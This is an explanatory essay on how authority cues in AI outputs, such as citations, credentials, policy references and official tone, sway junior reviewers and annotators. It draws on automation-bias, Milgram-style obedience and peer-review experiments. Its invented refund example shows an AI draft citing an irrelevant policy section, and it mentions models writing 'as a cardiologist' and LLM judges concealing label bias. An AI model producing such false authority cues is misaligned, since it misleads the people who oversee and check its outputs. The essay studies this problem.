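# Authority Cues in AI Outputs and Deference by Junior Reviewers and Annotators

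## Authority cues, junior reviewers and the judgements they make

An authority cue is a feature of a text that signals the standing of its source, such as a citation, a credential, a reference to a policy, an official tone or an endorsement. A writer can add or remove one without changing the substance. AI systems that answer questions, draft letters and label data produce such cues easily, and the people who check the results often have low rank, little experience or insecure employment. Whether the cues lead them to approve outputs they would otherwise reject is partly a psychological question, and research on obedience and on trust in machines goes back decades. The question also matters in practice to anyone who collects human judgements of AI.

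In an invented example, a shop uses an AI system to draft replies to customers, and new reviewers approve or reject each draft. A customer asks to return headphones after 40 days. The shop allows 30, but the draft offers a full refund. Suppose 100 new reviewers see this draft and 40 approve it. Another 100 see the same draft with the words "under section 4 of the policy" added, although section 4 is about delivery times, and 55 approve it. The 15 extra approvals are the cue effect, meaning the change in approval that comes from adding an authority cue to otherwise identical content. The 40 approvals of the plain draft need an explanation other than authority. Much of the research on people who accept wrong AI advice measures something like these 40 approvals rather than the cue effect.

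### Kinds of cue, and when a cue is evidence

Deference means accepting an output because of who or what appears to support it, beyond what the reviewer's own check justifies. It can be reasonable. If section 4 had allowed late returns, the reference to it would have been a good reason to approve.

Citations can be strong evidence because a reviewer can open the source and check whether it supports the claim. But an answer can cite a reputable source that doesn't support it. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro 100 consumer health questions, requested sources, and coded the 615 it returned. Established institutions such as hospitals, government agencies, journals and encyclopedias supplied 75.7% of them. Yet only 39.2% of the cited pages listed references, and 70.4% had no statement of medical review. A reader who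 trusts these pages because of the institution's name is mostly trusting a checking process that the page doesn't show. Jacques and colleagues also cite earlier work in which 50% to 90% of model-written health answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited.

A claimed credential is evidence if the person who holds it wrote or checked the text. When a language model writes "as a cardiologist", nobody holds the credential, so the phrase is not evidence. Labels that somebody else attaches are harder to dismiss, because they may be true. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) put one-sentence labels in front of answers, including some that attributed the answer to a "human expert in the field" or to a language model. The judges were language models that rate outputs in place of people. They preferred answers labelled as human to answers labelled as AI, and almost never acknowledged the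 label when explaining their choice.

Policy references are unusual because a policy can make an answer right, while a citation can only support it. If the referenced section exists and covers the case, that section settles the question. A reviewer with access to the document can check this in a minute or two, though one in her second week may not know where to look or how the sections fit together.

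Institutional voice is the sound of an organisation speaking: "our guidelines do not permit", "the department requires". It is weak evidence at best, since any model can imitate the tone, and it counts for something only when the channel guarantees the sender. How far wording alone can stretch is clear from *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), which kept a wrong answer fixed and varied the phrase around it, from "One source suggests" through "It is strongly suggested" to "According to the verified source". Nothing in the strongest version lets a reader find the source or learn who verified it. (That experiment, too, tested language models and not people.)

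Endorsements by others, such as "approved by the legal team" or "most users preferred this answer", are good evidence when the endorsers knew the subject and judged independently, but poor evidence when each endorser saw the previous one's verdict. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), which catalogues the biases of model judges, separates the pull of authoritative references (authority bias) from the pull of majority opinion (a bandwagon effect). The distinction makes sense for people too, because a crowd of strangers has no authority over them.

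### Four review tasks and where the judgements go

In a pairwise preference vote, the reviewer sees one prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) writes each record as $(x, y^c, y^r)$, for the instruction, the chosen response and the rejected response. Public leaderboards pool such votes to rank models. Developers also train on them, for instance with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the chosen kind of answer and less likely to produce the rejected kind. If voters like long reference lists regardless of what the references contain, the leaderboard will favour models that supply them and training will produce more such models.

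Rating tasks ask for a score on a single answer. Developers average the scores to compare versions of a model, or use them to train a second model that predicts how people would score an answer. In these tasks, a cue effect is a shift in the average score. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge fallacies under different source labels, the mean overall evaluation was 3.90 under a human label, 3.57 under "Human+AI", 3.14 under an AI label and 3.02 with no label. The human label raised the mean by nearly a full point compared with no label, while the AI label's small increase was not significant. The figures come from the 415 participants who could correctly identify their label, so they describe people who noticed the cue, which a hurried reviewer may not do.

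The shop's reviewers approve or reject each output. Safety testing can involve similar judgements, when people grade a model's responses as acceptable or unacceptable and those grades inform decisions about release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A reviewer who passes a bad response because it invokes a safety policy introduces a small error into a decision of that importance.

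In pre-annotation, an AI system suggests a label, and an annotator (a person paid to label data or rate outputs) accepts or changes it. The resulting labels become training data, so an error that annotators let through can recur in the next model. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports next to a greenhouse-gas figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. Adding annotators does not necessarily remove such errors. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors in pre-annotated data were more systematic than the errors people made unaided, and systematic errors do not average out. High agreement between annotators can even mislead if they all saw the same suggestion.

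Model judges now do much of this work. Lai and colleagues list benchmark construction, data curation and model evaluation among the judges' uses. Studies of model judges are a good source of cue wordings to test on people, but they are not evidence of how people respond.

### What "junior" means

A reviewer can be junior in rank, because the person or institution behind the output can overrule her. She can be junior in skill, because she has not yet learned to find the errors. Or she can be junior in job security, because an agency or platform can stop sending her work if she rejects too much. These often go together, but a reviewer can easily be junior in one way and not another. A hospital trainee may have a secure contract but be at the bottom of a steep hierarchy. A retired accountant who labels financial documents online has the skill but no job security.

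The word "junior" can hide differences in experience and rank, as the workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment show. They had completed a median of 523 earlier tasks on the recruitment platform, so they were experienced at online piecework, but most were presumably beginners at emissions accounting. They earned £1.95 for the annotation task, and no superior had signed off the AI's figures. Their mistakes are evidence about the effects of skill, and possibly of attention, but not of rank.

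Evidence is mixed on whether experience protects reviewers from relying too much on AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI. In mammography, however, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy among radiologists at every level of experience.

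Comparisons between studies rarely isolate the effect of skill, because participants who differ in skill usually differ in other ways too. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people over-relying on automated advice and four that did not. Five of the nine used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. When domain experts did tasks like their real work, the evidence of over-reliance was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that lack of incentive is a large cause. That may be right, but the experts also differed from the online workers in knowledge and professional standing, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. The cause matters in practice because training should help reviewers who cannot find errors but will do little for those who find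 them and are afraid to say so.

### Automation bias and how to count it

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and note that it can persist despite contradictory information. A suggestion is enough to produce this bias, even without an authority cue.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes two errors. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because an automated aid failed to flag it, and an error of commission when they follow an aid's wrong directive without checking it or despite evidence against it. In one experiment, 80 students ran a simplified flight simulation with 100 events that called for a response. Half of the students had an automated aid. The aid failed to flag six events, and aided students missed an average of 2.44 of these, while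 unaided students missed 0.18. The aid also gave a wrong directive six times, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. The aided group still got more events right overall, 88.67 against 83.68.

The same pattern of a net benefit with new kinds of mistakes appears in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, where correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. But people do sometimes override a machine at work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined call workers who decided which cases to screen in while a fault caused some risk scores to display incorrectly. Their decisions tracked the correctly calculated score better than the displayed one.

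For label correction, Beck and colleagues use two rates. Let $I$ be the number of incorrect suggestions and $I_U$ the number of those that the annotator marks as correct; let $C$ be the number of correct suggestions and $C_O$ the number that the annotator marks as incorrect. Then

$$\text{Undercorrection} = \frac{I_U}{I}, \qquad \text{Overcorrection} = \frac{C_O}{C}.$$

The undercorrection and overcorrection rates are both necessary. The seven scored tables in the experiment had four wrong suggestions and three right ones. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have an undercorrection rate of 1, an overcorrection rate of 0 and an accuracy of 3/7. Someone who rejected every suggestion would have a higher accuracy, 4/7, without having thought any more about them.

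What these rates cannot reveal is whether the suggestion changed anyone's mind. An annotator who accepts a wrong label might have made the same error alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have each person answer before seeing the advice and again afterwards, and count only cases where one of the two, person or AI, started out right and the other wrong:

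$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches from a wrong first answer to correct AI advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and correct AI advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against incorrect AI advice}}{\text{cases with a right first answer and incorrect AI advice}}$$

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. A perfect reviewer scores 1 on both. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports them alongside a simpler "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. The switch fraction doesn't separate good switches from bad ones.

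Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. With plain AI advice, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%, so when participants were initially right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer about 28% of the time. I don't think pipeline owners should count all of those switches as deference.

Working alone, they chose correctly between two options only 55.5% of the time, so many of their correct first answers must have been close to guesses, and they had little to lose by abandoning a guess.

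Researchers define over-reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as accepting incorrect AI advice, which is the same as undercorrection. Schemmer and colleagues apply the term only to people who were right before they received the advice. The same reviewers can therefore look much worse under one definition than under the other.

### Five reasons to accept a wrong answer

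Suppose a new reviewer approves the wrong refund after reading an AI output that includes the phrase "under section 4 of the policy". There are at least five possible explanations, and they differ in how deleting that phrase should affect the reviewer's decision.

A junior reviewer who approves a draft that carries an authority cue may be obeying rank. She thinks the draft is wrong but approves it because rejecting it would mean contradicting people above her. Without the cue, she would reject it. The cue doesn't change her private opinion, so she would give the same low figure in both cases if someone asked her in confidence how likely the draft is to be right.

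Or she may be making a reasonable inference from the source's credibility. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds(right} \mid \text{cue)} = \text{odds(right)} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose a junior reviewer thinks a draft is as likely to be right as wrong, then sees that it has section numbers. If section numbers have appeared three times as often in right drafts as in wrong ones, she should now put the chance that it is right at 75%. Removing them would make her less likely to approve the draft, as it would if she were simply obeying the cue, but it would also lower her private estimate that the draft is right. The effect should fade once she learns that section numbers are equally common in right and wrong drafts, because they are then not evidence either way. This complicates experiments that add cues at random, since the cues carry no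 information within the experiment, but reviewers arrive with habits formed where they did.

Reviewers may defer to an output just to save effort, even if they have no respect for its source, because approving takes one click while rejecting may require a reason or a corrected value. If effort is the only cause, removing the authority cue changes nothing. But a cue can also serve as permission to stop checking, in which case removing it should make reviewers slower and more accurate. Skitka tested a related question, whether people who commit errors of commission fail to look at the contrary evidence or look at it and discount it. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed, and stated the reliability of each. Over 18 choices, scored +1 for the computer and −1 for the gauges, the average was 0.01. The general preference for the computer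 disappeared when the evidence was in plain view, which supports the first explanation, although some students consistently leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. Workload probably matters too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, reports that automation complacency occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention.

A junior reviewer may be unable to find the error. Beck and colleagues' workers caught 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the annotation rules. Every suggestion was attributed to an AI in the same way, so a difference in authority cannot explain the gap. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong will approve the refund draft with or without the cue, but one who has a vague doubt and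 cannot settle it may lean on the section number for that reason. Low skill can therefore both raise approval of the plain draft and enlarge the cue's effect.

The last candidate is anchoring, the pull of a first value or answer on later judgement. For numerical estimates researchers often measure it by the weight of advice,

$$\frac{F - I}{A - I},$$

where $I$ is the initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 that they adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues cite a typical value of about 0.3, and 0.54 for general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI. In their own model of the pathologists' estimates, the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the expert's first estimate, and more under time pressure. Some of that is sensible, since averaging two independent estimates tends to beat either one. The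 harmful part appears where the advice is wrong: inaccurate guidance overturned a previously correct assessment at a rate of about 7%. Deleting an authority cue should leave anchoring untouched. To weaken it, the shop would have to hide the draft until the reviewer had written down her own answer, because the promise of a refund is on the screen in both versions.

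## Obedience experiments and what they show about rank

A reviewer who obeys rank approves an output despite thinking it is wrong. The psychologist Stanley Milgram studied this kind of obedience at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, in experiments where participants were told to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Many participants told the experimenter that they should stop, but carried on because he told them to.

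### The procedure and the first result

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment on 40 men aged 20 to 50, each paid $4.50 to take part in a supposed study of memory. Each man met a second volunteer, who was really an actor, and the two drew slips to decide who would teach and who would learn. Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the actor was always the learner. The experimenter strapped the actor into a chair in the next room and seated the participant at a machine with 30 switches, labeled from 15 to 450 volts. Whenever the learner gave a wrong answer, the participant was told to give him a shock, one switch higher each time. The learner received no shocks, but the participant had felt a real one of 45 volts at the start and had little reason to doubt the rest.

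In this version the learner never spoke. He pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, and then went silent. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter had four replies, which Milgram called prods, to use in a fixed order: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue" and "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the participant still refused, the session ended.

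None of the 40 participants stopped before 300 volts, and 26 (65%) continued to 450. Fourteen Yale psychology students, given a description of the experiment, had predicted that between 0% and 3% would do so. The experimenter had no power to punish the participants, and they knew they would keep their payment whatever happened. Many sweated, trembled and objected as they pressed the switches.

### Changing who gives the orders

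To check whether the men would have given strong shocks without orders, Milgram let 40 participants choose the level themselves. He reported in *Obedience to Authority*, his 1974 book on the series, that 38 of them never went past 150 volts, the point at which the learner first protested loudly, and only one went to the highest level. This condition serves the same purpose as the plain draft in the refund example, since it shows what people do when no authority pushes them.

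By this stage the learner shouted through the wall and complained about his heart, but the number who obeyed fully in the standard version was again 26 out of 40. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the figures for all 23 conditions against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. The table shows the conditions that bear most directly on authority.

| Source of the orders | Participants | Went to 450 volts |
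|---|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room, at Yale | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| Experimenter in the room, in a run-down office building | 40 | 19 (47.5%) |
| Experimenter by telephone | 40 | 9 (22.5%) |
| Experimenter through recorded instructions | 40 | 15 (37.5%) |
| Fellow participant whom the experimenter put in charge | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| Fellow participant acting on his own idea | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Experimenter in the room, while two fellow teachers refuse | 40 | 4 (10%) |
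| Experimenter in the room, while someone else presses the switch | 40 | 37 (92.5%) |
| Nobody (participant chooses the level) | 40 | 1 (2.5%) |

When Milgram's experimenter gave orders by telephone instead of in person, full obedience fell by about two thirds. Some participants gave weaker shocks than he had ordered while assuring him that they were raising the level, evidently because they found it easier to lie than to refuse. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry's later analysis of Milgram's conditions found 33% obedience when the experimenter was away and 46% when he stayed. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that psychologists at SWPS University also concluded that a nearby experimenter raises obedience and a nearby learner lowers it.

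Milgram also tested whether people would obey an ordinary man. The experimenter left the laboratory after a staged phone call, before he had said anything about shock levels. An actor posing as another participant then proposed his own system, raising the shock one step with every mistake. Sixteen of the 20 real participants refused to follow him. When he tried to take over the switches himself, nearly all of them protested and five physically intervened. Milgram concluded that people respond to the source of an order, not its content.

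Haslam, Loughnan and Perry instead think obedience was low because nobody with authority had told the participants to raise the shocks. They point to the condition in which the experimenter explicitly let the actor set the level. There, 11 of 20 participants obeyed to the end, even though the actor was still presented as a fellow participant. They infer that researchers may have overrated the importance of legitimacy. But the actor did have some legitimacy, borrowed from the experimenter who put him in charge. An AI draft that cites the shop's returns policy borrows authority in much the same way. With only 20 people in each condition, the evidence for this reading is weak.

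The change of site is harder to interpret than textbooks tend to suggest. Milgram rented a sparsely furnished suite in Bridgeport, an industrial city, and ran the study under the name of an invented firm. Obedience fell from 65% to 47.5%, a drop he did not regard as significant. He suggested that people respond to the kind of institution and care little about its reputation, just as they will deposit money in a shabby bank. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 39 percentage points, so prestige might have mattered a great deal or not at all. Obedience at Yale had also dropped, to 20 of 40, when Milgram changed only the experimenter and learner.

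Two refusing peers, actors who sat beside the participant as fellow teachers, had a much clearer effect. One walked away from the machine after the 150-volt shock and the other after 210 volts, and 36 of 40 participants then refused to finish. Milgram thought the peers had shown participants that they could refuse and that nothing much happened to people who did. Disagreement between authorities also reduced obedience. When two experimenters of equal standing gave opposite instructions at 150 volts, 18 of 20 participants stopped at that point.

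### Criticism of the records, and a replication

Milgram's book covered only 18 of the 23 conditions. In one little-known condition, the learner was a friend or relative of the participant, and only 3 of 20 participants obeyed to the end. Across the 21 conditions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry count 323 obedient participants out of 740, or 43.6%, so most people stopped before that point.

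Tapes of Milgram's sessions show that the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted prods, so the 65% obedience rate partly reflects how hard he pressed participants to continue. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry add that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up, and that Milgram's notes suggest some conditions were difficult to take seriously. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, other researchers who went through his archive found that participants had been more distressed, and the deception less thoroughly explained to them, than he implied.

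Milgram answered some of these objections. He had asked the first 40 participants how painful the last shocks were, and their average answer was 13.42 on a 14-point scale. Since this was unflattering to admit just after pressing the switch, it is fairly good evidence that they believed the shocks were real. As for the distress, the textbook reports that a psychiatrist later interviewed 40 of the participants who had suffered most and found no lasting harm.

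Jerry Burger repeated Milgram's obedience experiment with 70 adults and published the results in 2009. He stopped at 150 volts to protect the participants, and chose that point because 79% of Milgram's participants who passed it had gone on to the end, at 450 volts. In the basic condition, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5%) in Milgram's version. If the 79% rate still held, about 55% would have gone to 450 volts, but that is an extrapolation from people who took part 45 years earlier.

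Burger also had some participants watch another person refuse, and 19 of 30 (63%) were still willing to go on. Miller, in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, notes that this was not a significant reduction. The result may differ from Milgram's finding about peers because one early objection is not enough to reduce obedience. Burger used one refuser where Milgram had used two, and he ended the session at 150 volts, when the first of Milgram's refusers had only just got up from his chair.

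### Submission to orders or belief in the project

Milgram thought an obedient person comes to see himself as the instrument of someone else's wishes and stops feeling responsible for what he does. *The Perils of Obedience* describes a participant it calls Fred Prozi, who repeatedly asked who would take responsibility if something happened to the learner. The experimenter said he would, and Prozi went on to 450 volts.

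The wording of the second prod, "The experiment requires that you continue," also mattered to Milgram. It leaves out the person who wants the experiment to continue. In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram (1974) argued that participants felt this demand went beyond any merely human command, and so never asked whose experiment it was. "The department requires" has the same grammar, and a language model can produce it as easily as any other phrase.

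In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, Haslam and Reicher (2012) argue that participants obeyed when they identified with the science and with the experimenter as its representative, and disobeyed when they identified with the learner. They reject the view that people blindly follow orders. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Nick Haslam who worked on *Meta-Milgram*.) The drop in obedience at Bridgeport fits their account, although the numbers there are too small to be strong evidence.

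Their best evidence comes from the prods. Only the fourth is plainly an order, and as Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) point out in *Shock Treatment*, participants refused nearly every time the experimenter used it. In Burger's replication, participants refused every time. They acknowledge the obvious objection that anyone who hears the fourth prod has already resisted three others and is probably determined to stop. But in a separate experiment, different participants heard different prods, and the fourth was still the least effective. The task was to attach negative descriptions to groups of people, so the harm was much milder than an electric shock.

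Haslam, Reicher and Millard also restaged Milgram's study with 14 professional actors, who had developed characters with a film director but didn't know what the experiment would be. All of them went past 150 volts, and almost all who heard the fourth prod refused to continue. Those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner tended to give stronger shocks. This is consistent with the theory, but a study of 14 people playing characters across five different versions can't establish much.

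In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test, which changed how participants saw the project but kept the task the same. They told some participants that an online task modelled on Milgram's would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science. In the first two studies, people in the neuroscience group completed more of the harmful trials, but the third study did not reproduce the effect. Of the experiments in this tradition, these come closest to testing an authority cue in a text.

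Participants obeyed more often when someone explicitly told them to raise the shocks, so the evidence on prods does not show that orders are useless. Obedience was 49% in the conditions with such orders and 12% in the three that left the level to the participants. Of the 323 participants who reached 450 volts, 311 were in the conditions with orders. However, simply telling people that they have no choice seems to fail. If the same holds for written outputs, a reviewer may resist "you must approve this refund" but accept "our returns policy protects loyal customers, so a refund is due here", because the second gives her a reason to agree.

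### Doctors' orders to nurses

Milgram's participants met the experimenter only once, whereas nurses take instructions from doctors every day. Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966) had a man telephone 22 nurses on their wards, introduce himself as a doctor they had never met, and tell them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label on the box gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules did not allow such orders by telephone. None of the nurses knew the drug, because the researchers had made it up. Twenty-one of the 22 prepared to give it before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would have refused.

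Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson (1977) repeated the experiment with 18 nurses and got nearly the opposite result. They used Valium, which every nurse knew, again at an excessive dose. The order came in the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues as they normally would. Only two of the 18 got as far as being ready to give the drug.

The difference in rank between doctor and nurse was the same in both studies. If anything, a doctor whom the nurses knew should have had more influence over them than a stranger's voice. But the nurses in the later study could recognise the overdose from their own experience and could ask someone else about it. Rank and Jacobson changed both things at once, and the studies were eleven years apart, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Hofling's nurses had the maximum dose printed in front of them,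 which suggests that access to the correct information is not enough if a person doubts her own knowledge. A new reviewer with the returns policy open in another window may be in a similar position.

Neither study shows what the nurses privately thought of the order. A study of midwives by Martin and Bull (2008) comes closer. According to JoVE's teaching text *Milgram's Obedience to Authority*, junior midwives first filled in a private questionnaire about good practice. A senior midwife then asked them to do something they had said they opposed, and most did it. This looks like submission to rank, because the midwives had already made up their minds. But some may have concluded that the senior midwife knew better, in which case she changed their opinion as well as their behaviour.

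### Orders from robots and AI supervisors

In most experiments that put a machine in charge, people obeyed it less than they obeyed a person. Derek Cormier and colleagues (2013) asked people to rename computer files by hand, a job they designed to be very dull, and had either a human or a small humanoid robot urge them to keep going. With the human in charge, 86% continued to the end of the session, compared with 46% with the robot. The task harmed nobody, so the experiment measures willingness to put up with boredom on a machine's instructions.

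In four experiments with 1,701 participants in total, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) found that people followed unethical instructions at work less often from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This seemed to be partly because participants attributed less of a mind to the AI.

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) found no difference in obedience between people instructed by a robot and people instructed by a human. They ran a shortened version of Milgram's procedure with ten switches, using a humanoid robot as the experimenter for 20 participants and a person for another 20. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten switches. With so few participants and obedience already at 90%, a real difference of 20 points could easily have gone undetected. But the result rules out the idea that people will hardly ever hurt someone on a robot's instructions.

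These findings apply most directly to an AI that gives orders in its own name. AI outputs under review are more often written on behalf of an organization, such as a shop or hospital. A reviewer who thinks little of the model may still respect the policy it is supposedly applying. Milgram's recorded instructions are a closer parallel to this situation. A recording has no mind and can't notice disobedience, yet 15 of 40 people followed it to 450 volts because they knew whose instructions it contained.

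### From the laboratory to the review queue

*Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* lists four ingredients of obedience: a legitimate authority, a demand the person sees as immoral, an inner conflict, and a resolution of that conflict in the authority's favour. A reviewer who overlooks an error has no conflict to resolve. In the greenhouse-gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, the online workers who missed most of the errors in applying annotation rules were probably not suppressing any objection. Obedience research therefore applies only to junior reviewers who have found the error, or at least suspect it.

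The effect of legitimacy probably carries over to those reviewers. The Bridgeport office results suggest that people will obey an institution even if it isn't impressive, and the case of the participant whom the experimenter put in charge suggests that authority can pass to someone with none of his own. Naming a real department may therefore be enough for an AI output to gain the reviewers' deference.

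Distance from the authority should weaken its effect, and text is even more remote than a voice on the telephone. But almost all of Hofling's nurses accepted a telephone order, so distance may reduce obedience less when the authority belongs to the organisation people work for. Distance from the harm increases obedience. When another man pressed the switch and the participant only read out the words, 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. Reviewers and annotators rarely meet the customer or patient whom an error will affect, and they can tell themselves that someone later in the process will catch it.

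Dissenting peers may matter even more, because many reviewers never see a colleague reject anything. Like Milgram's lone participant, they can't tell whether refusing is normal. Burger's result suggests, however, that one visible objection may not help much.

In Milgram's laboratory, an experimenter also sat a few feet away and used stronger prods when participants hesitated. A reviewer reading a finished draft in an ordinary queue faces neither pressure. But Milgram's participants kept their money if they refused, whereas a junior reviewer on a short contract may lose work. The experiments did not measure how much that risk adds to the pressure to defer.

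Milgram's procedure also built commitment by raising the shock 15 volts at a time. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, a recent study, lists the tendency to continue an activity once it has begun among the rival explanations of his results. A man who has just given a 300-volt shock can't easily explain why 315 is unacceptable. Most review decisions are separate, and rejecting one draft usually implies nothing about the previous one. The exception is a reviewer who has approved 20 refunds under the wrong section of the policy and notices the problem on the twenty-first.

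## Famous author names in scientific peer review

Peer review, in which researchers judge each other's work before a journal or conference publishes it, is a good place to look for the effect of an authority cue that nobody enforces. Milgram's experimenter could press a hesitant participant to go on, but reviewers usually work alone, with nobody pressing them to defer to a famous name on a manuscript. Peer review also allows an unusually clean test, because an editor can send the same manuscript to many reviewers under different author names.

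### One manuscript under two names

Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career colleague at Chapman University. Smith had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar at the time, and Inoua had 42. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used this paper in an experiment on reviewers. A finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith named as the corresponding author, some saw only Inoua, and some saw no name.

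The researchers randomly assigned these versions to institutions instead of individuals, so that colleagues would not compare notes and find different author names. In all, 534 people submitted reports. The main comparison uses the 313 whose invitation had mentioned no author, since the name could not have affected their decision to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
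|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The name also changed reviewers' answers to narrower questions, including one they could check in the paper itself. About 21% of reviewers who saw Inoua's name agreed that the data supported the conclusions, compared with 36% of those who saw no name and 58% of those who saw Smith's.

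Two further groups saw an author's name in the invitation. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the name was Smith and 28.5% when it was Inoua. Reviewers who accepted the paper knowing it was Inoua's recommended rejection 52% of the time, not significantly different from the 48% for the anonymous version. A little-known author seems to suffer most from reviewers who did not choose the paper. Annotators who work through an assigned queue also do not choose what they judge.

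Huber and colleagues studied one paper in one field. They point out that racial discrimination may have contributed to the gap between Inoua and Smith, since Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith is light-skinned. But discrimination can't easily explain why the paper did so much better with Smith's name than with no name. In an earlier experiment that Huber and colleagues discuss, Okike and others (2016) sent reviewers a fabricated study that listed two prominent researchers as its authors. The 119 reviewers who responded were more likely to recommend acceptance if they could see the names.

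### Famous authors at a computer science conference

Most evidence on prestige comes from ordinary submissions, where famous authors may simply write better papers. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tried to deal with this problem at a conference on web search and data mining. Each of 500 papers went to two single-blind reviewers, who could see who the authors were, and two double-blind reviewers, who could not. The researchers then modelled the odds that a single-blind reviewer would score a paper positively:

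$$\frac{P(\text{positive})}{P(\text{not positive})} = e^{\theta_0 + \theta_q q + \theta_f f + \cdots}$$

Here $q$ is the paper's quality as estimated from the double-blind reviews, and $f$ is 1 if the paper has a famous author and 0 otherwise. An author counted as famous if they had at least three earlier papers at the same conference and at least 100 publications overall. The remaining terms cover features such as the authors' institutions. If a famous name made no difference, $\theta_f$ would be zero and $e^{\theta_f}$, the factor by which a famous author multiplies the odds, would be 1.

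| Feature of the paper | Papers | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous author | 81 | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 |
| Author from a top-50 university | 135 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| Author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook | 90 | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 |

A paper with a 30% chance of a positive score would have a 41% chance with a famous author and a 47% chance with an author from one of the four companies. Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding a "reject" recommendation by about 3.2 compared with no name. The two outcomes are different, but a Nobel laureate may well impress reviewers more than a frequent conference author does.

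I would put less weight on the conference figures than on the experiment with Smith's paper. The quality scores from two double-blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so $q$ is a rough measure. If famous authors do write better papers, $f$ will capture some of the quality that $q$ misses, and names will appear to matter even if every reviewer ignores them. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) examines how this combination of noise and correlation affects the test. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names favoured top institutions, so the two groups may have brought different interests to the same paper. The names appeared only in the reviewing system, not on the papers, which made them easier to overlook and probably reduced their apparent effect.

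An institution's name on its own may have very little effect on reviewers' ratings. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, had 4,147 scientists in six disciplines rate abstracts that were identical within each discipline except for the author's university and country. On a scale from 4 to 20, the 99% confidence intervals ruled out average differences larger than about 0.3 points. But the participants read only an abstract, and their ratings had no consequences.

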